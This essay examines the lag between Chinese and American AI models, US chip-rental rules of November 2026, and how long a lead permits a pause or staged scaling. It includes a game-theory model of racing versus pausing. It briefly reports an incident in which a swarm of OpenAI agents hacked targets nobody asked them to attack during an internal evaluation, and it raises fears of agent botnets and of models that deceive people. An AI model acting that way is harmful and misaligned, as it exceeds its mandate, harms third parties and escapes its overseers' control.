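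Renting is Chinese companies' largest source of advanced chips. Until November 2026, American rules restricted the sale of these chips to Chinese companies but let the companies use them in foreign data centres. Most of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore, and ByteDance has a cluster in Norway. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet to the 300 servers they had rented there could have taken months.

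Sceptics of the export controls can point out that any increase in the lag since the summer of 2024 has been temporary, even though the controls were in force throughout. Anthropic argues that Chinese labs have stayed close by smuggling chips, renting them and using distillation. That is plausible, but nobody could test it until the autumn of 2026, because all three channels were open until then.

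### The rule of November 2026

On 19 November a US Commerce Department rule restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent computing power abroad. Operators of data centres outside the United States now need a licence to provide Chinese companies with computing power above the equivalent of roughly 750 H100 chips, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story of 26 November in The Business Times. Shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need licences. Operators already providing such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and the department will decide applications case by case.

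Training a leading model does not take many chips. An H100 performs about 1e15 operations a second at top speed. At 40 per cent of that speed, 750 of them would take about seven and a half months to supply the compute that Epoch estimates for Kimi K2.5.

Reuters reported two delays, both from anonymous sources. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source said that the defences against distillation had delayed it and that the chip rule could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot has released a major model roughly every six months. A source said the company expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, in which case Kimi K4 might come out around the middle of 2027. Moonshot has also scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia and is looking for capacity in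 Europe.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the limits on distillation should be felt sooner, because they affect post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model for particular tasks. Losing remote compute would hurt the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge said that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas Nvidia chips, whereas Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems built around its processors. Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term, although the shift could leave Chinese developers less exposed to foreign restrictions later.

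### Where the nine months come from

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Chinese models could trail by up to nine months. It attributed its starting estimate of three to six months to Mozilla, and cited Reuters on the chip rule and The Information on DeepSeek's difficulties with distillation, but did not say who had estimated nine months.

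Neither the Reuters story nor VOA's contains the nine-month figure. Applying Khan's "almost double" to the middle of Mozilla's range, four and a half months, would give roughly nine, but Tom's Hardware doesn't mention him. Tom's Hardware also cites Epoch's six to seven months for GLM-5.3 as a gap in intelligence, but Epoch's figure covers hacking. So nine months is best treated as a journalist's guess about the direction of change.

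Nine months wouldn't be a record, since Epoch AI has found Chinese lags of up to 14 months. Longer intervals between releases could produce a nine-month lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. A developer that releases a model every six months, each three months behind the frontier, is nine months behind just before its next release. If it released one every 12 months instead, its lag would peak at 15 months, unless a rival released something better in between.

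### What would show an effect by mid-2027

The November rule and the October defences amount to a natural experiment, because they are outside changes that hit some developers harder than others, so observers can compare them. The dates below assume that the relevant scores stay roughly where they were at the start of December 2026.

| Measure | Earlier record | Result that would point to a longer lag |
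|---|---|---|
| Release of Kimi K4 | Major Kimi releases in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 | No release by the end of March 2027 |
| Release of GLM-5.5 | Planned for November 2026 | No release by the end of March 2027 |
| An open-weight model above Kimi K3.1 Pro's 337 on the Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release | None by 2 June 2027, when the running lag reaches nine months |
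| An open-weight model level with Claude Fable 5.2's 368 on the Progress Index | Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release | None by 30 June 2027, a wait of at least 209 days |
| An open-weight model level with Claude Fable 5's 162.48 on the ECI | Longest completed wait in the 2026 data was 240 days | None by 4 February 2027 |

The two release dates are the weakest evidence, since developers often miss their own deadlines and might blame Washington for an ordinary setback. The next flagship's lag at release will be stronger evidence. If Kimi K4 arrives in June 2027 and matches a closed model from March 2027, Moonshot will have kept pace despite the delay. If it only matches a closed model from autumn 2026, the lag at release will have grown to about nine months, three times Kimi K3's lag on the Progress Index.

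Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index is a poor choice for this comparison because its tests keep changing. Tom's Hardware lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47, but that gap can't be compared with the much smaller one in July.

Comparing developers could help separate the two causes. If chips are the main constraint, Moonshot and Alibaba should fall further behind than DeepSeek, which has been preparing to use Huawei's processors. If distillation matters more, the effect should appear sooner and reach every developer that had relied on Claude, including those with enough chips. ByteDance would then lose less ground than the others from October onwards, because it had already stopped distilling in July.

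Existing operators can keep renting out chips until the February deadline, or perhaps longer if they get licences, so the first models that Chinese developers train entirely under the new rule may not appear before the summer of 2027. A lag can also grow because American models start improving faster while Chinese models improve at the same pace, so analysts should check whether the Chinese models' rate of improvement has fallen before attributing a longer lag to the controls.

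## How much time the lag gives a pause or staged scaling

A developer or government that slows down alone can do so only until somebody else has the same capability. That period is the containment window. It starts when a developer first has a capability and ends when an open-weight or foreign model matches it:

containment window = time held back before release + lag after release

Published lags leave out the time before a model's release, which can be long. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in October 2026 that the company had planned to release Mythos in February and then held back wide access for four months, according to the Russian article *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026). If the model was ready by February, its containment window on ExploitBench was six to seven months, rather than the roughly five counted from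 the April announcement.

Holding a model back for an extra month adds a month of containment only if followers learn from released models. ChinaTalk adds about two months to Epoch's seven-month Chinese lag, for a window of about nine months, because American developers often keep their best models internal while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. If American developers held every model for six months instead of two, and Chinese developers depended entirely on released models, the window would grow to about 13 months. If Chinese developers were instead making the same progress independently, they would still match each model about nine months after its developer first had it, and the lag after release would shrink from seven months to about three.

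ChinaTalk leans towards the hopeful case, reasoning that if learning from American models saves Chinese developers six months, holding models back for an extra six months would slow those developers by about the same amount. Estimates of the time saved by distillation range from a couple of months to half a year, and the true figure is probably in between. Either way, the leader's capabilities keep growing internally, so holding releases back is not a pause.

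### What an eight-point lead buys

The calculation below is a simple illustration based on Epoch's figures, not a published forecast. Suppose the leader is G points ahead on the ECI, the follower gains u points a year, and the leader slows down to v′ points a year. The gap then closes by u − v′ points a year, so

time until the lead is gone = G / (u − v′) years

Epoch's average gap for early 2026 was 8 points, and the frontier rises by 14 points a year. If the lag has been roughly constant, the follower must be gaining about 14 points a year too. If the leader stops, its lead lasts 8/14 of a year, or 6.9 months. If the leader slows to half speed, its lead lasts 8/7 of a year, or 13.7 months.

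Half speed sounds like twice as good a deal, but it isn't. During those 13.7 months the leader still gains 8 points, which would normally have taken it 6.9 months. It therefore ends up 6.9 months behind its original schedule, exactly as it would after a full stop. The leader's chosen speed cancels out of the general formula:

delay = G / (u − v′) × (1 − v′/u) = G / u

| Leader's speed | Points a year | Time until the lead is gone | Delay against the original schedule |
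|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 0 | 6.9 months | 6.9 months |
| Quarter speed | 3.5 | 9.1 months | 6.9 months |
| Half speed | 7 | 13.7 months | 6.9 months |
| Three-quarter speed | 10.5 | 27.4 months | 6.9 months |

G/u is the lag, so the leader can delay by at most the lag in total, whatever speed it chooses. Its speed affects only when the delay comes. A full stop puts all of the delay before the next gain in capability, which makes sense if the next model is the worrying one. Half speed spreads the delay over the next 8 points.

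Staged scaling divides the same lead time among several shorter pauses. Suppose a developer raises capability 2 points at a time and then stops for six weeks to test and correct the model. Two points normally take 52 days, so each stage takes 94. The developer can complete about five stages, over 15 months, before the follower catches up. With a 90-day test after each stage, it could complete only two before the follower caught up.

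The follower may slow down too, because it has less to copy once the leader stops producing better models. If its gains fell to 10 points a year, a full stop would last 8/10 of a year, or 9.6 months. If the leader continued at half speed, the follower would still have something to copy and might slow only to 12 points a year. The lead would then last 19.2 months, and the delay would be half that, again 9.6 months.

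Nobody has measured how much a follower would slow, and the drop from 14 to 10 is an assumption. The slowdown might also come late, because during a full stop followers could keep learning from the models already on sale until they had nearly caught up.

Planning a pause on the assumption of steady progress is also risky, because followers advance in jumps. When Kimi K3 arrived in July 2026, the running lag on Epoch's scores fell from 239 days to 133, so a developer counting on an eight-month lead would have lost almost half of it at once.

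### "An extra year or two"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) suggested that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if developers used the time for alignment. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to act as agents and there was little to learn from studying them. He changed his mind because of AI's growing role in building its successors and the July attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

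His extra year or two is a delay, so it should be compared with the 6.9-month delay, not with the 13.7 months that half speed lasts. At 14 points a year, the leader needs a 14-point lead to delay the frontier by one year and a 28-point lead to delay it by two. Twenty-eight points is about the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, to GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March 2026. Even if the follower slowed to 10 points a year, the leader would need a 10-point lead for one year and a 20-point lead for two, and it has about eight points.

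The lower end of his range is possible under more favourable assumptions. If ChinaTalk is right that unreleased models add two months to the lead, the lead is nine months, or 10.5 points. If the leader stopped completely, a follower gaining 10 points a year would take 12.6 months to catch up. A two-year pause would require a much bigger lead or an agreement with China.

Amodei accepts that the lead limits how long a slowdown can last. He warns that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead", so he wants the lead to be as large as possible. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, quotes this passage in the newsletter ChinaTalk. In *2028 AI leadership*, Anthropic said tighter controls could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would match his year or two almost exactly. His plan is coherent,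 but it depends on a lead that the United States doesn't have yet. The last of his three steps, coordination with China and other authoritarian governments, is the only one that could allow a slowdown longer than the lead.

### The November follow-up

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He proposed legislation instead, including speed limits on AI that builds its own successors. One of his principles, which is close to a legal requirement for staged scaling, would block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

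He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He called this substantial because, in his view, American companies are usually only a few months apart and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months, WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. Six weeks is about a fifth of a 6.9-month budget. Anthropic loses less time than that, because its smaller-scale research continues and makes up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

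The speed limit could use up more of the lead because it would apply to every new generation of models. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help build the next one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). If a developer trained two such models a year and made no progress while it waited, it would lose 120 to 180 days a year, and a 6.9-month lead would be gone in 14 to 21 months. This is an upper limit on the loss, because researchers would keep working during the wait and could still use older models.

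Arguably, the leader could wait without losing ground to China. METR, which had access to internal data and staff at Anthropic, estimated in November that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speed-up to AI. Suppose the leader could gain 28 points a year with that help while the follower gained 14. The leader could then spend half of every year testing and keep its lead, though it would not widen it.

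If AI is speeding up research at the leading companies, they would regain each year some of the lead time that a pause uses up. The evidence for this speed-up is thin, though. METR looked at one company and one kind of task, and Epoch's data to September 2026 show the frontier still rising at 14 points a year. Chinese developers can also use AI in their own research, including American models where they can get access. If the speed-up is real, it should appear on the general indices in 2027.

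### A rival three weeks behind

The 6.9-month lead is for the leading American developers as a group. A single company's lead is much shorter because its closest competitor is another American company. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it was only 0.77 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro on the ECI, which is about 20 days of progress at 14 points a year. The scores are uncertain by several points, so the true lead could be anywhere from zero to a few months, but it is clearly shorter than seven months.

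Anthropic's safety policy used to commit the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the 24 February version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

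The old promise was weaker than it sounded. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by someone who pushed for the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Anthropic had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones.

The numbers support Anthropic's new condition, which allows a pause only when the company has a lead. If Anthropic had stopped alone in June, the frontier would have moved past it after about three weeks. But the condition rules out a pause when the race is close, which may be when a pause matters most. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that "every month of lead will matter for safety too", because developers in a close race throw caution aside.

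A law that made every American developer slow down together would extend the time available for a pause from about three weeks to about seven months, because the closest competitor still free to continue would be Chinese. This is the best argument for legislation over voluntary restraint, and it doesn't depend on trusting any company's motives. Agreements between the companies are harder. Amodei says some of the most useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

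### Models that outsiders can't see

All these figures use released models. NDTV Profit's *Will Be Able To Trick Us* reports that in November 2026 more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that both companies had unreleased models significantly more capable than their public ones. If so, the American lead including unreleased models is larger than the indices show. At 14 points a year, each extra two months of private lead adds 2.3 points to the gap.

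Adding all of this to the budget would be a mistake. Nobody outside the companies has scored the unreleased models, and employees who are worried about a model may overstate how much better it is. A private lead also doesn't protect one American company from another, since both have unreleased models.

It also makes a pause harder to verify. A developer could stop releasing models while using its best private one to build the next, and from outside this would look the same as a pause. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. The best evidence of a delay is Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October, which disclosed one of more than a month. The blogger concedes that a false statement there would carry legal risk. Amodei proposes placing independent evaluators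 inside each company with the same access as employees, and Anthropic has started working with some.

Some employees think companies should keep their strongest models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*. The Hugging Face attack supports that view, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during an internal evaluation.

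### Stolen weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights no longer lags behind that model. The publicly measured lag may not change, though, because a government that stole a model would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret.

Even a modest monthly risk of theft could substantially reduce the time available for a pause. If the chance of theft were 5 per cent a month, a 6.9-month pause would have a 70 per cent chance of passing without a theft. The 5 per cent is only an example, since nobody outside the companies knows the real rate.

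The risk of theft depends on what the developer delays. A finished model held for six months before release can be stolen during that time, but a model whose training hasn't started can't be. This is a good reason to prefer Anthropic's November approach, which delays training, to a long hold before release. Anthropic says the delay was partly meant to protect its weights. It now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters and has fixed more than 18,000 security issues.

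### Would slowing down help China?

Opponents of a unilateral pause think it would give away the lead. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, has argued that a pause would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed out that Alibaba's chief executive had just announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, points out that Amodei's proposed law would bind only American companies.

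The arithmetic gives these critics a good deal of support. The lead is a matter of months, it can shrink suddenly, and estimates of it differ by a factor of two or more. If the true lead is four months and the United States pauses for seven, Chinese models will be ahead before the pause ends. It could also be hard to catch up again. If AI soon does most of the work of building better AI, whoever is ahead at that point might pull away, and a lead used up in 2026 wouldn't be available in 2028. On that view, the United States should save its lead for the most dangerous period.

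Their case is weakest in assuming that Chinese developers would keep up the same pace after drawing level. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind, rather than six or seven, if it couldn't follow closely behind American developers. The author calls this advantage "drafting", and it includes distillation, cheaper training data, proven methods and leaked ideas. Passing a stationary leader would therefore be harder than catching up with it, because Chinese developers would have to find out for themselves what works, with about a sixteenth of the computing power.

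ChinaTalk also argues that the leader can give up a lot of computing power and lose relatively little ground, because each step in capability takes several times more compute than the last. The formula for the compute lag is ln k / ln(r × g), and the Institute for Progress's estimate implies that r × g is about 13. On that estimate, if American developers gave up half their compute, their lead would shrink by ln 2 / ln 13 of a year, or 3.2 months. That is about half of the 6.5-month lead that the institute thinks remains after distillation. Giving up three-quarters of their compute would eliminate that lead.

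Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, especially if the question is whether China would go on to advance the frontier much further. mtslive, in *America First*, adds that pacing American developers would probably slow open models elsewhere, but calls the argument speculation. Both sides are speculating, since no leader has yet stopped long enough to show what the followers would do. Based on the evidence about compute and copying, the United States would probably keep its lead after a slowdown of a few months, but would probably lose it after a unilateral stop of a year.

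People who care about delaying dangerous capabilities, but not about who has them first, could accept that loss. If the United States continued its pause after China caught up, and Chinese developers advanced the frontier by 10 points a year instead of 14, each further year would delay the frontier by about three and a half months. Amodei rejects this trade because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

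### Is any lead ever enough?

Qian raises a different objection to the argument about China. In Washington, several people told her that the United States should first tighten export controls and block distillation so that it could slow down comfortably later. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Judging by the policies on offer, the answer seemed to be "the larger, the better".

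She argues that there has consistently been a lead for at least a year. Every evaluation found Chinese models months behind, yet people kept describing China as catching up or about to win. She attributes this to anxiety about China's other strengths, which people treat as frontier capability. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips that Chinese developers lack. Researchers who return to China get a lot of attention, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. If a seven-month lead doesn't count as a lead, a 14-month lead might not either, and "get ahead first" becomes a permanent reason not to regulate.

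This is a strong argument about politics. It is less convincing about whether a pause is safe, because the lead held while American developers were working at full speed and might not hold if they stopped. The average can also stay steady despite large swings like the one in July.

Qian's question has a numerical answer if the person asking for a bigger lead says what the time is for. Six weeks of security work needs a lead of 1.6 points, and a year of alignment research needs 14. The United States already has enough of a lead for the security work but not for the alignment research. Qian objects to calls for a bigger lead that don't name the delay it should allow. Amodei does name a delay, but he doesn't say how large a lead would let him start it.

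### When pausing is in a country's own interest

The arithmetic shows how long a leader can stop, but not whether it would want to or whether the follower might stop too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to study when a country would choose to stop developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in almost all economically relevant thinking. The preprint, from KU Leuven, the Future of Life Institute and other institutions, has not been peer reviewed.

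Their model has two countries, a frontrunner and a laggard. Each one either races or pauses. A winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, which would be a catastrophe for both countries, while a winner that paused has none. Pausing makes a country less likely to win. The choice depends on four things:

- the gap in capability between the two countries
- how much better it is to win than to come second
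- how uncertain the outcome of the race is
- C, the cost of a catastrophe, measured so that a safe win is worth 1

The table shows how large C has to be before each country would pause. I calculated these thresholds by putting the values for the paper's first scenario, in which the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low, into the paper's formulas. A gap of 0.2 is slightly larger than the loss from a pause, which is 0.15 on the same scale.

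| Decision | Countries level | Frontrunner ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner pauses if the laggard pauses | C above 1.6 | always |
| Frontrunner pauses even if the laggard races | C above 8.9 | C above 1.4 |
| Laggard pauses if the frontrunner pauses | C above 1.6 | C above 3.6 |
| Laggard pauses even if the frontrunner races | C above 8.9 | C above 16.4 |

Roussel and colleagues sort the results into four "worlds". When the countries are level, both race if C is below 1.6 (Preemption). Between 1.6 and 8.9, each would pause if it could rely on the other to do so, so the outcome depends on diplomacy (Trust). Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does (Safe Harmony). When the frontrunner is ahead by 0.2 and C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it (Subversion), which is the outcome opponents of a unilateral pause fear.

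A bigger lead therefore makes the frontrunner far more willing to pause alone, with the threshold falling from 8.9 to 1.4, but it makes the laggard less willing to join in, with the threshold for that rising from 1.6 to 3.6. Amodei wants both to widen the lead and to coordinate with China. In this model, widening the lead makes coordination harder unless both governments think a catastrophe would be very damaging.

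The model doesn't show whether a seven-month lead is long enough, because it doesn't measure the gap in months or specify how long a pause lasts. It also leaves out staged scaling, since each country must either race or pause completely. Roussel and colleagues expect a middle option to be rational only under very specific circumstances. The 15 per cent figure is their interpretation of expert surveys in which 38 to 51 per cent of researchers put the chance of very bad outcomes at 10 per cent or more.

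They also argue that governments increasingly see losing control as very harmful. Their evidence is mostly open letters, Western polls and the founding of government safety institutes, which shows little about what China's leaders think. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so this optimistic conclusion deserves more doubt than the formulas do.

China's leaders may not see themselves as racing to superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the United States could lose a race, provoke a war that turns nuclear, or see AI itself win. It also claims that only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of such a race. Alibaba's roadmap is evidence that at least one Chinese company is trying to build superintelligence, but not that China has a national programme to do so.

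The lead would last much longer if China slowed down, whether by choice or because the November chip rule forced it to. At 7 points a year, half the present rate, Chinese developers would need 13.7 months to close an eight-point gap with a leader that had stopped. Of the changes considered here, only this one would by itself extend the present lead to Amodei's extra year. The governments have so far agreed to talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents, neither of which limits how fast anyone develops AI.
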